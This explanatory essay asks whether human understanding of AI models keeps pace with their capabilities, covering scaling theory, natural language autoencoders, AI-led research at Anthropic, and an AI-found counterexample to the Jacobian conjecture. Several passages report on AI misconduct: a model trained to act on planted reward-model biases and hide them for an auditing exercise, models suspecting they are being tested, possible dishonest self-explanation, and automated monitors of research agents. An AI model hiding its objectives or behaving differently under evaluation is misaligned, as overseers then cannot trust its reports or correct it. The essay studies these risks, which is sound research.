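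Later experiments suggest that some jumps are real and partly a matter of luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers, varying only the random starting values at each network size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, those that could do it and those that could not, even when a continuous score replaced the all-or-nothing one. The researchers also made 80 copies of a language model with 500 million parameters, reset the last layer of each, and trained them further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the mixture, some copies scored almost nothing and others did at least as well as guessing. A model three times the size reliably learned the format from the same mixture. The chance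 of learning a skill may thus rise gradually with size, while a company that trains only one model at each size sees a sudden jump.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the networks. They studied five sizes of Pythia model, with ten training runs of each. In one test, a model was given a sequence of numbers followed by the beginning of the same sequence, which it had to continue. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. Every model with 160 million or more parameters did, but at a different point in each run. The ability appeared when several attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words a model draws on, began to focus on the relevant numbers instead of spreading their attention evenly. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into a version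 of the model saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared early. They still could not predict when a given run would learn the patterns.

This uncertainty matters most for safety when the ability is dangerous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that if a small increase in size or training time can bring a new ability, tests of a half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one. Tuning after the main training adds to the uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which such tuning brought out hidden abilities, so that models trained with similar compute differed widely in ability.

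Forecasts of test scores have nevertheless improved. Marin's team measures how probable a model finds the right answer, which improves smoothly even while the score is no better than chance, and converts the result into a score with a curve fitted to other models. In November 2026 van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, went further by giving small models help. They showed a model part of a worked solution, or blended its predictions with those of a stronger model, and varied the amount of help, H. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve in the sum

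β₁ × log₁₀(compute) + β₂ × H + β₃

Help and compute are terms in the same sum, so more of one can make up for less of the other. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 4, raising H by 0.5 would have the same effect as multiplying compute by ten. The researchers fitted the curve to small models given various amounts of help, then set H to zero and compute to the level of a large model.

They tested this on Marin's models and a set of school maths problems. They used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³, and came within 3 percentage points of its actual score of 25.9 per cent. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three sets of problems, hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

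This is the strongest evidence yet that researchers can forecast abilities that small models do not show. But van Adrichem and colleagues chose the curve because it fit the data and did not derive it from a theory of training. Their method also needs a test of the ability, with worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints, so it cannot warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

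### Is such a theory possible or useful?

Simon and colleagues answer five objections to their project. One is that decades have passed without a theory. They reply that other sciences were slow too, but the same reply would work equally well for a science that will never arrive, so it should not change anyone's mind much.

Theories of small parts of a system can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole. This is the reply to another objection, that theorists understand only toy models and language models are far too complicated. μP is a good example. The paper also cites scaling laws, but they are a weaker example because researchers found them by measurement.

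Some critics say that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters, and that equations for its parameters will never explain it. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology, and think that all three are necessary. The comparison is reasonable, but psychologists rarely draw on physics in their work. So far, interpretability researchers have mostly given theorists things to explain. Simon and colleagues hope to help them in return, for example by defining a feature precisely, but they still list this help among their open problems.

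A fourth group thinks the explanation lies in the data. Simon and colleagues say that researchers need both a theory of data and a theory of learning, and an exchange under *Quick Paper Review*, a critical forum post about their paper, supports this view. A commenter argued that sophisticated theory has explained so little about leading models that the missing part must be in the data. The reviewer replied that a rock cannot generalise from any amount of data, so the learner matters as well. The commenter was right that theories of data are further behind than theories of learning. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a good way to work that out from the three tasks' loss functions.

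The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that human experts will probably stay involved in the research, and that people who oversee AI will want a theory they can follow. The reviewer found this the weakest of their answers. The claim that experts will stay involved is only a forecast, but the point about oversight is much stronger because it would hold even if an AI system discovered the theory.

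The reviewer concluded overall that the paper makes a better case that there will be some theory than that the theory will be useful or cover much. In the reviewer's view, most of the work explains facts that people already knew, and researchers could have found even μP, the notable exception, by experiment or derived it from a simple toy model. The network with weights u and v is such a model. But a theory isn't worse for having a short derivation, and engineers do use the result. Marin's models, the largest of which has 25 billion parameters, follow a scaling rule of this kind. The reviewer's stronger point is that learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network".

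### One model and one answer

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), networks trained to sort lists learn one of two methods, only one of which still works on lists longer than those in training. When the starting weights are very small, each method appears in about half of the training runs. When they are very large, nearly every network learns the method that fails on longer lists. A theory of training could aim to predict these proportions, and an engineer who knew them could avoid very large starting weights. But the owner of a finished network would still have to test it on longer lists or look inside it to find out which method it uses.

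Simon and colleagues accept this limit, and say that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. A very good theory might predict that a language model of a certain size will get 95 per cent of questions about state capitals right. Finding out whether a particular model reaches "Austin" by way of Texas or has only memorised it would require studying the model's circuits. Nor would the theory explain why the model answered "Houston" in a particular case.

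## Whether explanations and discoveries made by AI give people understanding

AI systems have begun to help examine particular models. They also produce proofs and other results that people have to make sense of. In both cases, people may end up with a correct statement they do not understand.

### Turning activations into text

In a 2023 project, GPT-4 explained neurons one at a time. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which detected some of Claude Mythos Preview's unwritten reasoning, describes a whole set of activations in a few paragraphs. It uses two copies of the model, a verbalizer that writes the description and a reconstructor that rebuilds the activations from it.

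Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that plain copies of a model could not do this. A model never normally receives its own activations as if they were a word, and the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both copies a head start. They took the activations at the end of many short passages and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each passage. The verbalizer learned to write the summary from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The researchers then dropped the summaries. The verbalizer described new activations, and training made the descriptions that led to accurate rebuilding more likely. The measure of accuracy was:

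score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared distance of the real activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the error were 3 and the distance 10, the score would be 0.7. The head start alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

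The procedure doesn't require the two copies to use words in their ordinary sense, and a private code would work just as well. In some early runs without the head start, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. To check the finished tool for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The scores fell only a little, so most of the information was in the plain meaning of the words.

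The researchers also checked descriptions by editing them. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model started the second line, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house".

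These descriptions helped researchers find a fault in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

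Checking a description is harder when it concerns a belief, such as the model's suspicion that it is being tested, because nobody can look up the right answer. Fraser-Taliente's team instead changed things that should affect the suspicion. They compared tests with ordinary use, steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test, and rewrote test questions to sound more natural. The suspicion that the tool detected generally rose or fell as expected. In 7 of 16 sets of tests, the tool found unspoken suspicion in more than 5 per cent of conversations. These percentages are useful only for comparisons, because the researchers counted a conversation if any one of 50 sampled points showed suspicion, a rule they admit is arbitrary.

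### Invented details

Many of the statements in these descriptions are false. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which overstates what the experiments show. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente's team found that the verbalizer was right about general themes more often than about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

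The tool's training helps explain these errors. The reconstructor scores better if it can roughly locate the activations, and a false detail can help with that. The name of a Korean chronicle points towards Korean history even when the passage never mentions the chronicle. The researchers deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did the most damage on average, but deleting false claims on the right subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. So training gives the verbalizer some reward for plausible false details.

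*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well a description can identify activations without getting the facts right. A stand-in for a monitoring system scored a true description of some activations against a false one. When the false description was of other activations, the true one scored higher in all 320 comparisons. When the false description was a fluent rewrite with one, two or four claims changed, the true one scored higher only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. A description can therefore be specific enough to pick one conversation out of many and still be nearly useless for settling a disputed fact about it.

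More training may make this worse. Fraser-Taliente's team found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but the writing got worse. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that descriptions became more useful for predicting what a model would do but contained more unsupported details. Chen proposes rewarding a description for how well it captures the whole range of activations that would fit it, instead of a single set. In three families of open models, this kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the increase in unsupported details.

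Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in another way, partly by letting the tool draw on several layers and several points in a text. They tested it on tasks such as detecting when a model had made something up without saying so. Every score rose early in training, but some fell with long training. Someone who looked only at the rebuilding score would miss this decline.

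Anyone can catch a false claim about a passage by reading the passage, but there is no text to check when the claim is that a model meant to mislead whoever graded its work. Claims of this kind matter most for safety, and the measured error rates do not cover them.

### Agents as investigators

Researchers have also had AI agents do the investigating. In one exercise, Fraser-Taliente's team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted fault. Its makers had trained it on invented documents about an imaginary Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. These included favoring recipes with chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide this. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the fault and its cause. It could talk to the model and,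 in some versions, search the training data, use a sparse autoencoder or read natural language descriptions.

Agents with the descriptions could find the cause without seeing any training data, something the researchers had not reliably observed with earlier tools. Typically an agent noticed chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions and found the behaviour labelled as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual biases but not the idea that connected them. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, did well with a simple search, and the descriptions did not improve their results.

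The verbalizer in this exercise started as a copy of the faulty model, so it had also learned about the imaginary study. Some of what it wrote may have come from that earlier learning rather than from the activations it was describing. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the model was computing at that moment, though it hardly matters for finding the fault.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to describe their own features, predict how changes to their activations would affect an answer, and identify which words in a prompt had influenced the answer. Tens of thousands of examples were enough for the models to answer new questions with some success. A model trained to explain itself usually did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable.

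This is the best evidence for the optimistic view that explanation will speed up as models improve. Thousands of agents could label a large model's neurons at once. If models also have privileged access to their own workings, a more capable model might be harder for people to study but better at explaining itself. However, Li's team treated the results of existing interpretability methods as correct, so their models could learn to repeat those methods' mistakes. A model that has learned to deceive might also explain itself dishonestly. Fraser-Taliente's team hope that a verbalizer would be more honest than the model it describes, because its training rewards it for capturing that model's activations, but they call a related part of the argument speculation.

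People can test an explanation that is too complex to follow, although the main objection to such explanations is that people cannot verify them. If an explanation with a million parts correctly predicts what a network will do in thousands of new cases, people have good reason to rely on it. But they were already in this position with the network, which also gave good answers for reasons they could not follow. They have gained reliability, and possibly control, but not understanding in the sense of being able to explain the behaviour themselves.

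An AI system could shorten the explanation enough for a person to understand it, but somebody would then have to check that the short version was faithful to the long one. In the auditing exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 marked the agents' reports after two researchers had marked 22 of them by hand and adjusted its instructions until its marks matched theirs. This is a sensible way to apply a little human judgement to a lot of material, but it works less well if the difficult cases differ from the ones people marked.

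### Who understands a design that AI produced

The same question applies to the research that produces new models. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed figures that AI companies could report regularly. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

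In this estimate, "led" means level 4 on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached level 5. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as messages between staff, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warning about using AI to evaluate work that AI has done.

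A supervisor at level 4 knows what the task was and can see whether the result is better, but may not know why. This is an example of what Horvitz and West call "operational opacity". But the 26 per cent does not measure how much of the design nobody understands, because an agent's research leaves behind code, test results and often notes that a person can read, whereas a trained network leaves only parameters. So the staff could in principle understand an AI-led project as well as one led by a colleague, if they took the time.

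People are unlikely to follow most of the research that AI agents do, because there is so much of it. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions and blocked roughly 21,000 of the month's billion decisions. A separate system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. These reviewers were looking for misconduct, not trying to follow the research, but the ratio of 1 in 2,000 flagged transcripts gives an idea of how little of the agents' work anyone reads closely.

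Anthropic has said that AI's growing role could make AI systems harder to understand or control. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which models develop their successors without help. Rare faults could then compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", as quoted by The Decoder.

People outside the company understand even less. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations the same kind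 of access that its internal risk assessors have.

### A counterexample and its explanation

Mathematics is a good test of Kissinger's claim that AI adds to human knowledge but not to human understanding, because a computer can confirm that a result is correct even if nobody understands it. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the famous Jacobian conjecture was false. He had used Claude Fable 5, and credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from Alpöge's post on social media.

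The Jacobian conjecture concerns sets of formulas that turn one list of numbers into another, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the formulas stretch or shrink a tiny region around each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, points that lie very close together never end up in the same place. The conjecture was that, in this case, no two points at all end up in the same place, so that anyone could work back from the outputs to the inputs. Claude's counterexample has three inputs, x, y and z:

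first output = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

second output = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third output = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Three different inputs give the same outputs.

| x | y | z | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3/2 | 13/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3/2 | 13/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone can check the table by hand. In the second row, for example, the third output is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The only other step is a short calculation to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with a proof-checking program, as others had on the day of the announcement.

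None of this explains why such formulas exist. Multiplying out the determinant could leave more than 1,300 terms that vary with x, y and z, yet every one of them cancels. The three formulas have only 360 possible coefficients in total, so the cancellation looks like an enormous coincidence. The mathematician and Fields Medallist Terence Tao thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to find such formulas. In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), he set out to explain the cancellation so that it no longer looked like a coincidence.

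His explanation starts with school algebra. Multiplying t − 1 by (t − 2)(t − 3) gives t³ − 6t² + 11t − 6, and so does multiplying t − 2 by (t − 1)(t − 3) or t − 3 by (t − 1)(t − 2). Someone who has only the product can't tell which pair it came from. But if they get a slightly different product and know that its first factor was close to t − 1, they can find the product's three roots, pick the one near 1 and recover both factors. This works as long as the root of the first factor stays apart from the other two and a rule fixes how to share any overall multiplier between the factors. Multiplication of this kind can therefore be undone close to any given point but not overall, which is the combination that the conjecture ruled out.

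These pairs of factors have too many dimensions for the counterexample, so Tao restricts them to a slice. The slice must also be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Only one of the three kinds of slice works. Tao verified this by calculation but had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

His account passes the tests of understanding that apply to a neural network. It led to new formulas and the prediction that their determinant would be constant. He calculated the determinant to be −1, and the formulas turned out to be Claude's apart from trivial changes. The account also shows which parts matter, since another kind of slice would not give a counterexample. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen looked for simpler reasons and explained which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas, but not their coefficients.

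Tao's post is dated 21 July, a day after the announcement. He said he had used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations, so AI contributed to the understanding as well as the discovery. This one case is enough to refute Kissinger's later claim that AI "inherently" does not further human understanding. But it was an easy case, because the whole discovery fits on three lines.

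### When solving stops being evidence of understanding

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluids with friction. Its paper is 166 pages long but, according to the Hindustan Times article *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, contains little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide.

Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. They objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because solving them "is only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, nobody could solve a famous problem without new ideas, so a solution was a sure sign that somebody had them. Other mathematicians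 then spent years discussing and simplifying the ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. If AI produces solutions faster than people can do this work, the solutions will pile up and ideas may stop passing from one generation to the next.

The argument is strong because it holds even if the proofs are correct. A measure that worked when only people solved problems no longer works, for much the same reason that a good result on a safety test means less once models can recognise the test. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compared it to the difference between climbing Mount Everest and being dropped on the summit from the air.

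In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but pointed out that mathematicians routinely build on theorems they do not fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, rests on thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen argued that understanding was already selective and spread among many people, and that a group of mathematicians could study a machine's proof in the same way.

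Nguyen's example shows that a single person need not understand a whole proof, but it does not show that nobody needs to understand any of it. Each part of the classification had an author who could explain it to a colleague, while a machine's proof may start with nobody who can explain any part. Nguyen's further claim that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury" is even weaker, at least for anyone who has to apply a result to a case the theorem does not quite cover.

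M. Levent Doğan, whose reply appears beside Nguyen's, agreed with the declaration about understanding but blamed mathematicians for having rewarded output for decades. He also asked why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain limited in other ways. That question may matter more than Nguyen's history, because if an AI system can both find and explain a proof, the proof need not stay obscure for long. Mathematicians can test the explanation by using it to prove something else.

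In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, questioned whether understanding is everyone's primary goal. He wrote that some mathematicians seek understanding to solve problems, while others solve problems to understand, and that the subject has benefited from both. But he agreed that people learn from trying. His failed attempt as a boy to prove Fermat's Last Theorem taught him about sequences of differences, which he later understood much better than he would have otherwise. People do not learn in this way from a published solution, however good the explanation.

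Gowers also described a new instance of Sutton's bitter lesson. His group in Cambridge had tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by first working out how people do it. Language models can now prove such theorems without those insights, which removes one of the group's main reasons for the work. He still thinks how people find proofs is worth studying.

### Learning from a system that nobody can explain

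Outside mathematics, people often want to use a network to learn about something other than the network itself, such as a disease. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a model's opacity need not prevent this. She thinks the main obstacle is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent.

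One of her examples is a network that recognises skin cancer in photographs. Nobody can follow its computation, but doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can help them learn more about that relationship. She contrasts it with a network said to predict people's sexual orientation from pictures of their faces. The second network is no more opaque, but there is little independent evidence of a link between facial features and orientation, so its success explains nothing. It may have been picking up differences in grooming or in how people pose.

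Sullivan's argument fits the antibiotic halicin, which biologists can study directly, but it helps less with proofs. A machine-checked proof has no link uncertainty, since it is about the theorem itself, yet people can accept it without knowing why the theorem is true. Evidence of a link may be necessary for understanding, but it is not always enough. The argument also doesn't help people understand the network itself, which Amodei needs to do to rule out deception.

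Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether chess experts can learn from an opaque system. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players do not. They searched its activations for patterns that distinguish the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They then tested whether four grandmasters could learn the remaining ideas.

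Each of the four grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then saw AlphaZero's choices for those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four matched AlphaZero more often at the end than at the beginning, though by very different amounts. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. The result is encouraging but not conclusive. A comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices would have made the evidence stronger, because some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles.

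The researchers could not put most of these ideas into words, so the grandmasters had to work them out from examples. They came to understand chess a little better, but did not learn how AlphaZero computes its moves. They were among the best players in the world, and a beginner shown the same positions would probably have learned nothing.

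## Is the gap growing? What the measures show

Capability and understanding have no common unit, so anyone who asks whether the gap is growing has to decide what to compare. Researchers can't subtract the number of neurons counted in a study from the number of puzzles solved on a test.

One way to compare understanding with capability is to measure understanding by the most capable model that people can explain, which puts both on the capability scale. In a hypothetical example, the best model's capability doubles every year while researchers slowly work their way up through the older models.

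| Year | Capability of the best model | Capability of the best model people can explain | Difference | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 15 | 4 years |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 56 | 3 years |
| 5 | 256 | 64 | 192 | 2 years |

The lag, the age of the best model that people can explain, falls from four years to two, while the difference in capability rises from 15 to 192. Between years 3 and 5, capability rose by 192 points and understanding by only 56, but capability multiplied by four and understanding by eight. The same table therefore shows the gap growing by some measures and shrinking by others.

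The difference is very hard to shrink while capability keeps doubling. In year 6 the best model would reach 512. Even to hold the difference at 192, researchers would have to explain a model at 320, which would be only about eight months old. The lag would have to fall from 24 months to about 8 in a single year.

Which figure matters depends on what a person wants to know. A hospital that plans to use one model for five years might accept a two-year lag, since it would have an explanation for the last three years. Someone who fears what the newest model could do should care more about the difference, because the explained models may lack the abilities that make the newest one dangerous.

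### How fast capability is rising

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which a model has to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May of that year. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 95.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

That is a rise of almost 93 points in 18 months, but it is a poor guide to the overall pace of progress. People write tests like this because current models fail them, so scores start near the bottom. Scores also have a ceiling, so the next model can gain at most 4.2 points, however much better it is.

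A November 2026 estimate from METR, the independent evaluator that saw Anthropic's internal evidence, is more useful here because it concerns speed. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. The estimate covers only Anthropic, whose models may be improving at a different pace on work with vaguer goals.

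A given lag is more serious when capability grows faster. In the invented table, a two-year lag means the best model is four times as capable as the best one people can explain. If capability doubled every six months instead, the same lag would mean a factor of 16. Interpretability researchers would have to halve the lag to one year to keep the ratio at four.

Other measures of capability have risen much less than the puzzle scores. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison of Claude with human researchers on decisions about how to do AI research. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, matching the human researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This 14-point gain may well matter more than the 93-point gain on puzzles, but there is no agreed way to compare them, so even capability alone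 has no single growth rate.

The same paper illustrates the trouble with softer evidence. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive, which the paper describes as probably too high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure measures how much the company uses its models, and staff may use a model more because it got better, because it got cheaper or because a manager told them to.

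### Counting labels

Understanding is harder to measure than capability, and the most popular measure is the share of a network's parts that someone has labelled. One weakness is that this share depends heavily on what researchers count as labelled. In a 2023 OpenAI project, GPT-4 described every neuron in GPT-2 XL and a program scored the descriptions. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3 per cent, had a description that scored at least 0.8. The project's most generous measure gave 1.7 per cent for the same network.

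Even a score of 0.8 meant only that the description accounted for most of a neuron's behaviour when it fired most strongly. OpenAI added that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that the method worked poorly on larger models. If the least interesting parts are the easiest to label, the share of parts labelled will rise faster than researchers' ability to explain what the model does.

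Another problem with features is that nobody knows how many there are. When Anthropic published its catalogue of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the researchers wrote that they had no estimate of the total and did not know how they would tell when they had found them all. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reports that they were not sure the question even made sense. Amodei's figure of a billion or more concepts is a guess about the same unknown. The 30 million features found would be 30 per cent of the total if there are 100 million, 3 per cent if there are a billion, and 0.3 per cent if there are 10 billion.

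The number of features found also depends on how large an autoencoder researchers choose to train. A larger one usually produces more features, so a company could raise its count by spending more on computing. Axios reports that finding every feature might take more computing than training the model did, and that each new model might need its own catalogue. If each one does, the count would start again with every release and would be a poor measure of whether researchers are catching up.

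### Explaining prompts and predicting behaviour

Another measure is the share of prompts for which researchers can explain the model's answer. Anthropic's circuit-tracing team reported in 2025 that it got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried. This measure is closer to what people want than a count of labels, because it concerns whole answers. But the researchers judged for themselves what was "satisfying", and the result depends on which prompts they chose.

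The share of short prompts that researchers can explain would be a misleading measure of whether the gap is growing, because people are giving models longer work. The circuit-tracing prompts were mostly short, and a few dozen words could take a person several hours to analyse. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* mentions that Mythos Preview beat human researchers on tasks with a time horizon of 40 hours. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 words during such a task, and an analyst needs two hours for every 30 words. The analysis would take about 6,700 hours, or more than two years at eight hours a day. Even if researchers could always explain a quarter of short prompts, the share of the models' real work that anyone could explain would fall towards zero.

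In principle, the best measure is how well researchers can predict what a model will do in new cases and change its behaviour on purpose, since that is what understanding means. This measure can also mislead, because predictions may succeed only when the test cases resemble ones the researchers already knew.

A fair version would compare people who have an explanation with people who do not. Suppose people who only watch a model guess its behaviour correctly 70 per cent of the time, and people who also have an explanation get 80 per cent. With next year's model, the figures are 55 and 75. The explanations have become more useful, adding 20 points instead of 10. But even with an explanation, people understand the new model less well than the old one, because it is harder to predict. A researcher could therefore report progress or decline, depending on whether they cited the gain from explanations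 or the accuracy people reached with them.

Researchers rarely run comparisons of this kind. A team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade for evidence that people could use the explanations. According to *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, only 253 of them mentioned any evaluation by people, and 126, or 0.7 per cent, backed up their claims with tests on people. The team had expected 30 to 40 per cent. Explainable AI is a much wider field than mechanistic interpretability, and some of those papers may have had no need of human subjects. Still, the measure closest to the definition of understanding has the least data.

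### Two models and their lags

A count of labels allows a rough calculation of the lag, because Cammarata published estimates for an old model and a newer one at the same time. His estimate for GPT-2 XL is in whole neurons, while the one for Qwen3-32B is in neuron poles, the two opposite directions in which a neuron can push the model.

| Model | Released | Share with one main job or meaning, October 2026 | Age at that time | Number without one |
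|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | about 70% of neurons | about 7 years | about 92,000 neurons |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | about 90% of poles | about 1.5 years | about 330,000 poles |

If a model counts as labelled once researchers can name a main job for most of its parts, the lag fell from about seven years for GPT-2 XL to a year and a half for Qwen3-32B. The two models were measured in different units, but the lag still fell, since most neurons in Qwen3-32B would still have one job at each end. The Hindustan Times reports that the estimate for GPT-2 XL comes from a sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way.

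The change in standards is a bigger difficulty. GPT-2 XL was far from meeting the stricter 2023 standard when it was about four years old. The two models might not meet it even now, in which case neither lag has ended.

The calculation also has a flaw that better data on these two models would not fix. Cammarata examined both at about the same time, so each lag is the model's age when he looked. If he had examined a model released the week before and found that 90 per cent of its poles had one job, its lag would have been a week. The essay reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3, in a passage that thezvi quotes. A lag measured this way stays long until somebody invents a good enough tool, then falls at once for every model the tool works on. The drop from seven years to one and a half therefore reflects a single improvement in tools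 and standards, and cannot be projected onto future models. Whether the lag stays short depends on whether the same tools work on the models that companies build next.

The last column gives a different impression. The share of parts without one main job fell from 30 per cent in GPT-2 XL to 10 per cent in Qwen3-32B, but their number rose because Qwen3-32B is much larger. Its 330,000 poles without one main job must belong to at least 160,000 neurons, compared with 92,000 such neurons in GPT-2 XL. The share is more useful for judging roughly how a typical part of the network behaves, but the number matters more to someone searching for a hidden mechanism, who has more places to look.

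### Anthropic's goal for 2027

Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He did not say how reliable the detection had to be or which problems counted. Nobody can count undiscovered problems, so the closest anyone can come to checking the goal is to plant faults in a model and see how many the auditors catch. This takes many faults. If auditors caught 8 out of 10, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 44 and 97 per cent, which is too wide a range to show that they catch most faults.

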